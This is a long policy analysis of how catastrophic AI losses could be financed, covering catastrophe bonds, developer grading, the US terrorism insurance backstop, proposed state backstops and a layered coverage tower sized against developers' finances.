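One proposal is to combine two triggers. A measured event would move the money into escrow, and a court's finding of liability would release it. The money would then still be available if the court ruled after the bond's original end date. But victims would still have to wait for the court, and investors could lose the use of their money for years after a power cut that had nothing to do with E. Investors would probably charge more for that risk.

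A measured trigger would work much better if the loss came from the failure of an AI service. Leung and colleagues suggest triggers such as an outage, a suspension or a rollback (a return to an earlier version of the model). Customers can time an outage and know whose service failed, and Hannover Re's small cyber bond already uses this kind of trigger. Yet Leung and colleagues doubt that an outage trigger would closely track insurers' losses. They expect catastrophe bonds to be the fifth of six possible arrangements to appear, ahead of only a government backstop. An outage bond would also pay nothing for the attack on the grid, since E's service could run normally throughout.

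### Would a developer behave differently?

In the example with $100 million of cover, the worst grade costs a developer $4 million a year more than the best. That is 0.003% of Anthropic's $131 billion in cash. If the market grew to $5 billion and each of five developers had $1 billion of cover, the difference would be only $40 million a year for each developer. The testing programme in the first section's example costs $3 billion. To save that much in a year by having the best grade instead of the worst, a developer would need $75 billion of cover ($3 billion ÷ 0.04). Managers might care about a poor public grade for other reasons, such as losing customers, but an index could create that pressure without a bond.

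Price changes across the catastrophe bond market could exceed the surcharge. The average multiple on new catastrophe bonds fell from 6.87 in the third quarter of 2023 to 2.29 in the second quarter of 2026. For a bond with an expected loss of 2%, that would cut the coupon from 13.7% to 4.6%. This drop of about nine points is more than twice the four-point difference between the best and worst grades. A developer could become more dangerous and still pay less on its next bond if a few quiet hurricane seasons had lowered prices across the market.

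A licence requirement would put more pressure on developers to improve safety than the coupon would. If a developer could not operate without cover and no investor would buy its bond, it would have to improve its safety or stop operating. But the bond market can close for reasons unrelated to the developer, as it did for months after Lehman Brothers collapsed. A strict licence rule could then shut down a careful developer that needed to renew its cover.

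Cover this small would hardly make a rich developer careless either. A much larger bond might, if it paid for losses that the developer would otherwise bear. When Credit Suisse arranged cover for operational risk, the risk of failures such as fraud and system breakdowns, it had to bear the first CHF 3.5 billion of losses itself, Artemis reported. Zurich Insurance provided the policy and passed most of the risk to investors through a $222 million bond in May 2016, according to Artemis' *Operational Re Ltd*. Artemis also reported that no single event could trigger the bond. The riskier notes paid 5.5%, but most specialist investors still did not invest.

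Credit Suisse bought the cover mainly to reduce the capital it had to hold against operational risk, according to Insurance Journal's *Credit Suisse’s Catastrophe Bonds Should Outlive the Bank* (2023). The bonds had not paid out when the bank collapsed in March 2023. They show that some investors will insure a company against its own mistakes, but a single AI catastrophe could never trigger a bond with these terms. An AI bond could keep the large first loss and allow a single event to trigger payment. If it paid only after the developer had lost $20 billion of its own money, victims would receive more and the developer would still pay everything it could afford.

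### Who would grade the developers?

Letting a developer choose and pay its own grader would create the conflict of interest that Weil has criticised in safety auditing. Credit rating agencies had the same conflict before 2008, and they gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later failed. Papyshev and colleagues suggest that a neutral body could assign auditors in rotation from an approved pool. The auditors could not sell consulting services to the developers they assessed, and an oversight board would recheck a random sample of their reports.

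Those rules would make graders more independent, but they would not turn a grade into a probability. Papyshev and colleagues want auditors to assess a system's average impact (μ) and the uncertainty about it (s). They also say that auditors cannot predict unpredictable behaviour and can only certify that a developer follows the best available practices. Investors would have to estimate an expected loss from that certificate themselves. If one developer scores 80 on the index and another scores 60, investors have no record of past disasters from which to tell whether the second developer's expected loss is 10% higher or three times as high. Developers would also learn which practices and tests affect the score, and could concentrate on those even if other work would prevent more harm.

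Trout and many colleagues, including Weil, argue that catastrophe bonds cannot replace safety standards, underwriting and audits, because someone must still do a costly risk assessment before a bond can be sold. Reti and Weil expect the first bonds to be small and individually designed while the methods behind the index mature. The grades behind the surcharge would then be least reliable at the start, when no AI bond had yet been through a loss and investors would have to rely on the grades most.

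## Terrorism insurance and proposals for a state backstop for AI

Reti and Weil hope that AI catastrophe bonds could one day hold $3 billion to $5 billion. A $100 billion loss would far exceed that amount, and the state would pay most of it if it had agreed to. The United States has had such a backstop for terrorism losses since 2002, and the proposals for an AI backstop either borrow from it or try to avoid its faults.

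### How terrorism cover disappeared

Before September 11, 2001, American businesses had terrorism cover largely by default, because standard commercial policies either mentioned terrorism or did not exclude it (Hemenway 2026, *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization*). Insurers generally charged nothing extra for it, according to Morningstar DBRS's *Terrorism Insurance 25 Years After September 11*. This was silent cover, like the AI cover in many policies today.

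The September 11 attacks cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, according to *The hidden coverage gaps behind America's terrorism backstop* (Snape, 2026). Within weeks, reinsurers stopped covering terrorism. Insurers could no longer pass the risk on, so they excluded terrorism from their policies or raised their prices sharply. Banks required insurance on the buildings they lent against, and many owners could no longer get it. Property lending and some large construction projects nearly stopped.

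Trout and colleagues put the total cost of the attacks at about $150 billion in 2026 dollars: $14 billion for lost lives, $42 billion for destroyed property, and about $94 billion for lost economic activity. They attribute most of the total to fear, which changed how people spent and travelled, and say only that insurers' withdrawal made things worse. Nobody knows how much of the damage more insurance would have prevented.

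Trout and colleagues still conclude that if insurers wait for a catastrophe before excluding AI, thousands of businesses could lose their cover in the same few months. They want insurers to exclude the catastrophic risks they now cover silently, so that everyone can see the gap and prepare for it. But exclusions alone would not provide the missing cover.

### How the federal programme works

The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which Congress passed in November 2002, requires the government to reimburse insurers for part of what they pay on commercial policies after a terrorist attack. Insurers pay no premium for this protection but must offer terrorism cover to their commercial customers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*. Insurers can charge what they like for the cover, and customers can decline it.

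The Treasury Secretary must certify that an attack was an act of terrorism. The attack must have caused more than $5 million of insured losses, and one or more people must have carried it out to coerce the American public or government. The government pays only if certified attacks cost insurers more than $200 million in a year. Each insurer then bears a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the types of insurance the programme covers. Above the deductible, the government pays 80% of the insurer's losses and the insurer pays 20%. If total insured losses for the year exceed $100 billion, neither the government nor the insurer has to pay the excess.

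The Treasury must later recover some of its money through a surcharge on commercial insurance policies. The amount depends on the industry retention, which is $58.7 billion for 2026, according to Insurance Business' *How 9/11 rewired American insurance*. The Treasury takes the smaller of the retention and the total insured loss, subtracts the losses insurers have covered themselves, and must collect 140% of the difference. Under the Act, the retention only determines this repayment, although the article describes it as the point where the government starts to share losses.

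In a hypothetical example, an attack causes equal losses among the customers of ten insurers. Each insurer collected $5 billion in relevant premiums the year before, so its deductible is $1 billion. The table shows, in billions of dollars, how the programme would apply to a $100 billion loss and, for comparison, a $30 billion loss.

| Step | $30 billion loss | $100 billion loss |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers' deductibles | 10 | 10 |
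| Loss above the deductibles | 20 | 90 |
| Government pays 80% of that | 16 | 72 |
| Insurers pay in total | 14 | 28 |
| Gap the Treasury must recover | 30 − 14 = 16 | 58.7 − 28 = 30.7 |
| Surcharge at 140% | 22.4 | 43.0 |

The Treasury collects more than it paid out after the smaller attack, but is still $29 billion short after the larger one, which it may try to recover but does not have to. Insurers pay nothing in advance for the programme, but much of the money is a loan repaid through the surcharge. This works like a retrospective assessment on businesses across the country, including those that never bought terrorism cover. The Treasury would probably be fully repaid even after an attack that cost insurers as much as September 11.

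Congress has renewed the federal terrorism insurance programme four times, and it now runs until the end of 2027. In June 2026 the House voted 373 to 15 to extend it to 2034. The House bill would also raise the minimum loss for certification from $5 million to $10 million, starting in 2029 (Roundtable Weekly, 2026, *House Passes Seven-Year TRIA Reauthorization*). The Senate passed its own seven-year extension without opposition on September 28 (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). The two bills differ on key thresholds (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*), and insurers' trade groups have asked Congress to agree on one version (Recamara, 2026, *Insurers press Congress to settle TRIA differences before year-end*). Congress does not appear to have done so yet. None of the five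 bills the president signed on December 2 concerned terrorism insurance (White House, 2026, *Congressional Bills H.R. 2302, H.R. 2400, H.R. 5254, H.R. 7834*).

### What the programme has achieved

Terrorism cover became available again, and Snape puts the share of businesses that now buy it at between 60% and almost 80%, depending on the measure. The Society of Actuaries (2017) credited the programme with making cover widely available at affordable prices, and the Washington Examiner's *Renew the terrorism risk insurance program* describes premiums in 2026 as still relatively modest.

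It is harder to say how much of this the programme caused. No attack has ever triggered a federal payment, and 25 years without another attack on that scale would probably have brought prices down anyway. Michel-Kerjan and Kunreuther titled their 2018 study of the programme *A Successful (Yet Somewhat Untested) Case of Disaster Financing*. The Bush administration concluded in 2005 that terrorism was already "broadly insurable" in much of the country and that private insurers would eventually replace the government. Insurance Journal's *Bush Administration Policy Questions Need for Renewal of Federal Backstop* (2005) objected that the administration had not estimated how far premiums would rise or how many businesses would go without cover in the meantime. Congress renewed the programme that year, so the administration's prediction was not tested.

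Researchers at RAND, a policy research institute, argued in 2007 that the programme ultimately saves taxpayers money. They reasoned that insurers can pay for more of the smaller, likelier attacks if the government covers the largest ones, according to Claims Journal's *RAND Study Finds Taxpayers, Policyholders Benefit from Terrorism Insurance Backstop* (2007). Insured businesses presumably also need less emergency aid from Congress.

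Free cover may also make insurers less careful. Suppose one of the ten insurers above already insures enough buildings in a single district to use up its $1 billion deductible in one attack. If it insures another $2 billion of buildings there, they could add $2 billion to its losses without the programme, but at most 20% of that, or $400 million, with it. It therefore has much less reason to spread its business across several cities or ask for better security.

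Trout and colleagues call the programme a straight subsidy and cite a 2011 study by Erwann Michel-Kerjan and Paul Raschky as evidence that it has caused moral hazard. *Insuring Against Terror?*, a 2003 article in the Yale Law Journal, describes federal programmes more generally, including flood insurance, as "rife with moral hazards", but acknowledges that private insurers had trouble estimating terrorism risk.

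Free state cover would be more dangerous for AI than for terrorism, because it could raise the chance of a disaster if it made developers less cautious. An AI developer decides how its model works, how much to test it and when to release it. A building owner can do only a little to discourage terrorists, and a careless insurer does not make them more likely to attack.

### Would terrorism cover pay for an AI catastrophe?

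The existing US terrorism insurance programme could already pay after some AI disasters. It covers cyberattacks that the Treasury Secretary certifies as terrorism. Pool Re, a British terrorism reinsurer founded after IRA bombings in London, has covered physical damage from cyber terrorism since 2018. If a political group used an AI agent to shut down a power grid, the damage might qualify.

Most of the catastrophes that worry AI researchers would not qualify for the US terrorism insurance programme. A blackout caused by a model's own error would fall outside it because no person would be trying to coerce the government. A criminal attack on the grid for ransom might not qualify either. The programme also reimburses insurers only for claims under their policies, so every AI exclusion in those policies reduces what it could pay. RAND found in 2007 that cover for nuclear, biological, chemical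 and radiological attacks was rarely available even with federal support. If a terrorist used a model to build a biological weapon, the attack could therefore be certified but cause few insured losses for the government to share.

The think tank FDD (2026) reached a similar conclusion about cyberattacks in a comment to the Treasury in May. It argued that the terrorism programme does not suit cyber risk and proposed a separate federal reinsurer that would start to pay once total losses passed a set amount, whoever had caused them. Insurers would keep part of the loss, the government's liability would be capped, and taxpayers would be repaid afterward. Without a test of motive, the programme would cover the ransom attack, but because it would be limited to cyber insurance, it would still not cover a pandemic.

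### Three designs for an AI backstop

Nicholas Stetler's *Reinsuring AI*, first published in April 2025, would require frontier developers to buy private liability insurance, with the industry pool and federal reinsurance above it. To qualify, developers would have to meet criteria that could change with the technology. Stetler hopes these criteria would turn safety practices into conditions of insurance and make "predictive licensing regimes" unnecessary. In practice, the criteria could be hard to distinguish from licensing, because if the law requires insurance and insurers will not sell it without federal support, a developer that fails the criteria cannot operate.

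In a September 2026 paper for CSIS, Gregory Allen argues that Congress should prepare a backstop but introduce it in stages. The government would first build a database of AI incidents and map what insurers exclude. Allen says a backstop created before then would be "authorized in the dark". Federal money would cover only losses beyond what the industry's own money could pay, and the law would define in advance which model failures count, how large the losses must be and who certifies them. Allen mentions $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars, but considers the order of the layers more important than the figures.

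The government layer in the July 2026 report by Trout and colleagues would also begin where private cover ends. Their diagram of the layers is only illustrative, so it gives no dollar figure for where the government layer starts. In return for this cover, they write, the state could ask for commitments including better security, more openness and contributions from developers to programmes that deal with disruption caused by AI. Trout had gone further in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), which proposed that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge fees based on a survey of experts.

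| Scheme | Where the state starts to pay | What it charges | What it demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism programme | Above each insurer's deductible, once losses pass $200 million | Nothing in advance, then a surcharge on policyholders | Insurers must offer cover |
| Stetler | Above private insurance and an industry pool | No price in the paper's abstract | Compulsory insurance and changing eligibility criteria |
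| Allen | Above private insurance and an industry pool | No premium specified | Incident data first, and a defined trigger |
| Trout and colleagues | Above the private layers | Possible premium contributions | Possible security and transparency rules |

All three draw on the Price-Anderson Act. Allen and Trout both describe its top layer as the government's, but that layer now contains no federal money. An AI law that copied it exactly would therefore guarantee victims a procedure but no federal money.

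Allen's trigger would also need careful wording. The term "foundation model failure" covers a defective update that disables thousands of businesses, but it may not cover a model that gives a terrorist accurate instructions for making a pathogen, since the model has done what its user asked. The law could instead cover any catastrophe to which a frontier model substantially contributed. Somebody would still have to investigate, and a Treasury Secretary who had to certify the event would know that certifying it committed the government to spending billions.

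The main disagreement is about timing. Allen wants loss data before Congress commits money, whereas Trout and colleagues warn against waiting for losses to clarify the risk. Congress could learn a lot from an incident database about frequent harms such as wrong medical codes and fraudulent invoices, but much less about engineered pandemics, so waiting for data might not help it decide how large the backstop should be. Data would still help insurers price the lower layers, and the more they covered, the less the state would have to cover.

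The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey doubt that a special programme is needed. They argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI would prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a specialist market should develop as it did for cyber risk. Allen replies that if they are right, the backstop would never pay out and so would cost nothing. The government would spend no money on claims in that case, but even an unused backstop can make firms less careful, and the government bears the risk every year the backstop is in place. Abraham and Sharkey's argument is stronger for everyday claims than for a $100 billion loss, which the cyber insurance market has never faced.

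### Subsidy, political pricing and capture

Suppose the state promises to pay up to $100 billion in losses above the private layers, and there is a 1% chance each year that it will have to pay all of it. The expected cost is $1 billion a year. If the state gives this cover free to five developers, each receives a subsidy of $200 million a year, and the most dangerous developer gets as much as the safest. Free cover also reduces the incentive to take precautions, as it did for the testing programme in the first section's example.

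Charging a premium would fix this only if the premium was roughly right, and Congress would be under pressure to set it too low. Developers would feel every increase at once, while taxpayers might not notice an undercharge for decades. If the true chance of a payout was 3% a year and the state charged for 1%, it would be giving away $2 billion a year. But there would be a 74% chance of ten years without a payout (0.97¹⁰), and the programme would seem to be making money. Trout and colleagues note that the Price-Anderson system has earned the government a modest net profit, but this offers limited reassurance because no American reactor accident has ever used up even the site's own insurance.

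Free programmes are also hard to end. When the terrorism programme came up for renewal in 2005, the administration doubted it was needed. 21 years later, nobody in the Senate opposed extending it for another seven years. Businesses, banks and insurers benefit, and everyone else doesn't see what it costs them until there is an attack.

A state backstop also risks regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over its regulators. The officials who set the conditions for cover would need technical advice, and much of the expertise is inside the companies that want it. Refusing cover to a leading developer could also hurt the wider economy. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that AI investment accounted for more than one percentage point of American growth in 2025, and that the top AI companies produced about three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns after ChatGPT's launch. A government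 might hesitate to shut down one of those companies over a failed safety audit. But a Treasury that expected to pay for a disaster would have a stronger reason to insist on the audit than it has now.

The best reply to these objections is that the state already provides the cover and gets nothing for it. Trout and colleagues call the government the de facto insurer of last resort, because it cannot credibly promise not to help disaster victims. Japan paid most of the cost of the Fukushima disaster through a body it set up afterward. In the United States, victims of September 11 could accept money from a federal fund instead of suing, so taxpayers bore costs that might otherwise have fallen on the airlines. An AI developer can reasonably expect similar treatment.

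The likelihood that Congress would pay for an AI disaster anyway supports a backstop that charges developers much better than one that doesn't. Suppose there is a 1% annual chance of a $100 billion disaster and an 80% chance that Congress would cover it without a formal promise. Taxpayers already bear an expected cost of $800 million a year, and a formal promise would raise that to $1 billion. If developers paid an annual premium of $1 billion, taxpayers would be $800 million a year better off than now. If developers paid nothing, taxpayers would be $200 million a year worse off and would have lost their chance to set conditions.

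It also matters whom the state rescues. Congress could pay victims and still let the developer go bankrupt. Shareholders would then lose everything, so they would have some reason to fear a disaster. A backstop that took over the developer's liability would protect shareholders too. The state could avoid protecting them by paying only after the developer had spent all its own money, or by taking shares in the company in return, as Japan did with TEPCO.

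Congress could also make the industry bear the cost through repayment. The terrorism surcharge falls on businesses that had nothing to do with the attack, but after an AI disaster Congress could impose a similar surcharge on frontier developers alone. If five developers split a $43 billion repayment equally over ten years, each would owe $860 million a year. This would give them a reason to watch one another, as Friedman hopes shared liability would, but the payments might come due while their revenue was collapsing.

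### Where Washington stands

CSIS wrote in September 2026 that the federal government had not said whether it wanted AI insurance to expand or contract. The administration has favoured light regulation of AI but has also used export controls to restrict some of Anthropic's models, and neither policy determines who should pay after a catastrophe.

Officials take the danger seriously. In April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, met leading banks to discuss the threats from Claude Mythos, according to *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026). The Treasury also asked for public comments this year for a report on how well the terrorism programme works. That report would be a natural place to recommend federal cover for cyber or AI losses. Trout and colleagues suggest the smaller step of having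 the Treasury's insurance office use the programme to commission studies of possible AI catastrophes.

Congress has concentrated on preventing harm. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would make large frontier developers hire licensed outside verifiers and would fine those that broke the rules up to $1 million per violation per day. There is no federal money for victims in CSIS's account of the draft. The draft would also override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models, but states could still regulate how people use them. It is not clear whether the override would cover a state law making developers strictly liable.

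Some states are moving toward liability relief without a backstop. Under an Ohio bill, courts would presume that a developer was not liable for a harm if a licensed verifier had checked its system for that kind of risk. A victim could overcome the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that the developer had engaged in intentional misconduct, misled the verifier or hidden a danger. A California bill would give certified systems a similar safe harbour. Connecticut has passed a milder version, a voluntary trial starting in July 2027 in which verification would count as evidence in court. Fathom, the non-profit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, paid for the CSIS paper that recommends them.

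Verification might prevent some disasters, but a presumption like Ohio's would reduce what victims could claim after those that still happened. Developers would also need less liability insurance, which would leave less money in the lower layers of any tower. Congress limited nuclear operators' liability too, but it promised victims federal money in return.

China has a clearer policy, but it is meant to help companies adopt AI faster. In March 2026, four government agencies issued guidelines that made AI a priority for specialised insurance and called for a national system of risk reserves. The state-controlled insurer PICC already covers businesses whose AI-generated content infringes copyright or damages someone's reputation. CSIS describes nothing in these measures that would pay for a catastrophe.

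## How much the layers could hold for an AI catastrophe

In July 2026, Trout and colleagues drew a coverage tower without amounts. Developers' accounts and catastrophe bond prices provide enough numbers to fill it in roughly. The version below, in billions of dollars, assumes a law that requires each of five frontier developers to post $20 billion of collateral and join an industry pool.

| Layer | Attachment point | Exhaustion point | Size |
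|---|---|---|---|
| Collateral of the developer at fault | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Industry pool | 20 | 70 | 50 |
| Catastrophe bonds | 70 | 80 | 10 |
| State backstop | 80 | No limit | No limit |

Ordinary insurance would add little to the total. Trout expects that no insurer would sell a developer much more than $500 million of cover, which is less than 1% of $80 billion. The private layers would hold about five times as much as the American nuclear tower, but they would be backed by five companies instead of the owners of 95 reactors.

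### What a developer could pay

Anthropic held $131 billion at the end of June. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams 2026) reports that among companies other than banks, only Google and Berkshire Hathaway had more. When Anthropic went public in November, investors paid $93.5 billion in the offering, of which $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to selling shareholders (Anthropic 2026). Seven companies, most of them its suppliers, bought another $26 billion of shares privately. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026), citing the final prospectus, reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the two sales after fees. Added to the June balance, that makes $248 billion, not counting anything the company has earned or spent since June.

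Some of the new cash replaced financing that had already been promised. Google and AMD paid $12.5 billion for shares, and the future financing they had agreed to provide fell by the same amount. This is better for victims because the promised financing had conditions attached and the cash does not.

Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion at its IPO price, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). That is about six times its cash, and a catastrophe could destroy most of the value beyond that cash before any victim reached court.

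Anthropic also needs its cash for other obligations. Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) reports that by early November the company had signed $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing. About $70.7 billion of its commitments falls due in the twelve months after September 30, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third quarter's rate of $17 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that the total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated computing payments.

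These contracts could take most of the money in a bankruptcy. Suppose Anthropic's model causes $100 billion of harm, its business collapses, and victims share the $248 billion equally, dollar for dollar, with suppliers that claim the full $895.4 billion. Each creditor then recovers

248 ÷ (100 + 895.4) = 25%,

so the victims get $25 billion. The assumption is harsh, since suppliers could rent the unused computers to somebody else and would lose much less than the full contract price. If they could claim only a quarter of it, victims would recover about $77 billion. And if Anthropic stayed in business, it could pay the whole $100 billion. The same balance sheet is therefore worth anything from $25 billion to $100 billion to these victims. Collateral of $20 billion provides nearly as much as the worst of these outcomes, and it doesn't depend on how the bankruptcy goes.

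OpenAI would find it much harder to post the same $20 billion as collateral. It expects to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*). In early December it was still trying to close a $20 billion funding round, and the collateral would use all the money from that round. It also has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive. If it borrowed the $20 billion at 10% and earned 3.7% on Treasury securities, the collateral would cost it a net $1.26 billion a year.

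OpenAI's models are not obviously less dangerous than Anthropic's, so a difference in risk would not clearly justify requiring less collateral from OpenAI. If collateral depended on wealth, victims would have the least protection when the developer responsible was least able to pay for a disaster. Setting it by risk could force a developer with little cash to slow down or sell shares, but this is closer to what liability law aims for, since a company that cannot afford to insure its victims is taking the risk at their expense.

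### What the pool could collect

A $50 billion pool with five members needs $10 billion from each. If the developer at fault is insolvent, the other four must pay $12.5 billion each, provided they have agreed to cover the missing share. Reactor owners and shipowners instead owe no more than a fixed amount each, and a similar limit of $10 billion would leave this pool with $40 billion if one member were insolvent.

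If the four did agree and paid over seven years, about as long as American reactor owners would take, each would owe $1.79 billion a year. The table compares that bill with the finances of three likely members. It doubles half-year figures and quadruples quarterly ones to estimate a full year, although a disaster would probably make the following year worse.

| Company | Recent finances | The yearly bill in comparison |
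|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 | 23% of cash flow |
| OpenAI | Expected cash burn of $40 billion in 2027 | Increases the burn by 4.5% |
| Alphabet | Operating income of $40.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026 | 1.1% of operating income |

Alphabet, which owns Google, looks by far the safest. Its operating income in the table comes from Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). But according to Rijo's *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (2026), the company spent $51.4 billion that quarter on data centres and other long-lived assets, $9.1 billion more than its business produced in cash, and sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes. Alphabet could still pay the full $12.5 billion at once by cutting a quarter's investment by about 24%. OpenAI has no such profits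 to redirect, so it would have to persuade investors to pay for a competitor's disaster.

Anthropic's position is harder to judge. It made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit in the second. But Rijo explains that it had bought $5 billion of computing at expensive short-term rates and taken $2 billion of non-cash charges. It also has enough in the bank to pay the bill for many years. Members with large reserves make the pool stronger than their income alone would suggest, as long as they still have those reserves.

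Spreading the bills over several years makes them affordable but reduces their value. At 4% interest, seven equal yearly payments totalling $50 billion, starting a year after the disaster, are worth about $43 billion on the day it happens. Only $7.1 billion would arrive in the first year.

### What investors and reinsurers could add

Reti and Weil estimated that developers might start with up to $500 million of catastrophe bonds, so a $10 billion layer would be 20 times as large. At their suggested coupon of 10% to 14%, the layer would cost $1.0 billion to $1.4 billion a year, or $200 million to $280 million for each of five developers. Even the higher amount is about 0.4% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue.

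The members could get the same cover more cheaply by promising another $2 billion each to the pool. If a disaster has a 2% chance per year of using up the layer, those promises would cost the members a combined average of $200 million a year. Bonds would cost them $800 million to $1.2 billion a year more, but the money would not depend on the members' own finances after a disaster. Some of those finances look weak, so the extra cost seems worth paying for at least part of the tower.

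Finding buyers would be harder than paying the coupon. The catastrophe bond market held $67.6 billion in November 2026, so the $10 billion layer would equal 15% of it and be almost seven times the size of the largest deal in the second quarter. A mutual could avoid selling the whole layer at once by selling a third of it each year in three-year bonds, but buyers would still have to accept that one event could wipe out all three sets of bonds. Trout and colleagues point out that capital markets as a whole have far more money than the insurance industry. Pension funds could easily supply $10 billion if they trusted the price and the trigger.

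Reinsurers are the other possible source. The broker Aon counted about $715 billion of global reinsurance capital at the end of 2024, including catastrophe bonds, and the total has probably grown since. A $10 billion layer is only 1.4% of that. But the same capital also has to cover hurricanes, earthquakes, plane crashes and much else, and no reinsurer will stake its survival on one new risk. If reinsurers together were willing to lose 2% of their capital in a single AI disaster, they could add $14 billion to the tower. That would reduce the state's share of a $100 billion loss from $20 billion to $6 billion, but barely change its share of a $1 trillion loss.

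### Four losses from $10 billion to $10 trillion

The table applies four losses to the original tower, without extra reinsurance. It assumes that every layer pays in full and that courts hold the developer liable for the whole loss. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Loss | Developer | Pool | Bonds | State | State's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 100 | 20 | 50 | 10 | 20 | 20% |
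| 1,000 | 20 | 50 | 10 | 920 | 92% |
| 10,000 | 20 | 50 | 10 | 9,920 | 99.2% |

A $10 billion loss, about what the CrowdStrike outage cost, would use half of the developer's collateral, and neither its competitors nor taxpayers would pay anything.

The private layers would pay most of a $100 billion loss, the amount Trout and colleagues use for the direct damage in their worst case. For comparison, TEPCO has received about $78 billion to compensate people for Fukushima. If this tower had existed in Japan at the time, its private layers would have covered that $78 billion without state money, although the bill has kept growing.

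A $1 trillion loss would exceed what the tower could pay by $920 billion. Trout and colleagues think AI catastrophes may resemble the worst cyberattacks, which in plausible scenarios would cost North America and Europe trillions of dollars in lost output over five years. The private sector could not close the $920 billion gap. If the five developers had to fill it through the pool, each would owe $194 billion. Even if the world's reinsurers contributed their entire $715 billion, leaving nothing for any other disaster, the tower would still be more than $200 billion short.

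However, the size of the gap depends on what counts as a loss. Of the $150 billion that Trout and colleagues attribute to September 11, deaths and destroyed property made up $56 billion, or 37%. If a $1 trillion catastrophe divided the same way, and courts awarded nothing for the wider economic slowdown, claims on the tower would total about $373 billion. The state would then pay $293 billion, or 79% of the claims. Workers and businesses would still lose the other $627 billion, and Congress would be under pressure to help them too.

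Covid-19 is the best recent guide to a loss of $10 trillion or more. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that it would cost the United States about $16 trillion, roughly half in lost output and half in deaths and damaged health. An engineered pandemic could be worse. To pay $9.9 trillion, the government would have to borrow more than twice the roughly $4.6 trillion that Congress provided in Covid-19 relief, while tax revenue was falling. It might support survivors for years, as it supported households in 2020, but they would receive far less than a court would award.

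The table's figures also depend on the state having promised to pay without limit. If the backstop were capped at $100 billion, the whole tower would hold $180 billion, and a $1 trillion loss would leave $820 billion unpaid. An American backstop also might not help people in other countries, where most of the deaths could occur in a pandemic that began with help from an American model. The Brussels Supplementary Convention of 1963, which adds to the Paris Convention, commits its members to a shared layer of compensation for nuclear accidents, but there is no similar treaty for AI.

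Some losses are too large for any state to cover. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the risk that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Hubinger considers the risk from current models low and worries about much more capable successors that AI systems help to build. Even if this estimate is far too high, no layer would pay out after such an event, because nobody would be left to make a claim. A catastrophe that destroyed a government or its currency would also leave the state backstop unable to pay, even if many people survived.

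### When the layers fail together

So far each layer has been able to pay because its finances were nearly independent of the disaster. A hurricane in Florida, for example, does little harm to a pension fund in Canada. The members of an AI pool, by contrast, sell similar products and own parts of one another, so a disaster caused by one could leave the others less able to pay.

Google owned 13.4% of Anthropic after the listing and Amazon 14.6%, according to Zinner. At the offer price, Google's stake was worth about $201 billion. If a disaster at Anthropic cut its value by 90%, Alphabet would lose $181 billion on paper, more than a year of its operating income, in the same week as it got a bill from the pool. It would also risk losing a customer that has committed to spend $121.3 billion on its cloud services. Alphabet's results already swing with the value of such stakes. It gained $99 billion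 in the second quarter of 2026 from holdings such as SpaceX and Anthropic, then lost $8.7 billion on its shareholdings in the third, according to the Chinese news report *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (凤凰网, 2026).

A paper loss would not stop Alphabet from paying $12.5 billion, but it would make lenders more cautious, and a weaker member might default. Suppose the developer at fault goes bankrupt, one other member cannot pay, and nobody has agreed to cover missing shares. A $100 billion loss would then be divided as follows, in billions of dollars.

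| Layer | Every layer pays | Two members default | Cash in the first year after the defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's collateral | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Industry pool | 50 | 30 | 4.3 |
| Catastrophe bonds | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| State backstop | 20 | 40 | 65.7 |

Two defaults double the state's final bill. The state must supply almost two-thirds of the money in the first year, because the three solvent members pay only a seventh of their combined $30 billion that year. It would later recover the other $25.7 billion from them if they stayed solvent. A dispute over the trigger could also delay the bond payout, leaving the state to supply $75.7 billion in the first year. The state would have to be ready to lend on this scale even if its layer were described in law as a last resort.

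The collateral and the bonds hold up best in this example because both consist of safe assets set aside beforehand. The collateral would lose this advantage if a developer could post its own shares or its stake in a competitor. The rule would have to require cash or Treasury securities, even though developers could provide shares far more easily.

Reinsurance could weaken along with the pool. Trout and colleagues say that a collapse in AI shares would hurt even insurers with no AI customers, through their investments. For example, a reinsurer with $150 billion of investments and $50 billion of capital could comfortably pay $25 billion of AI claims. If its investments fell by 20% in the month before the claims, it would lose $30 billion and have only $20 billion of capital left, too little to pay them.

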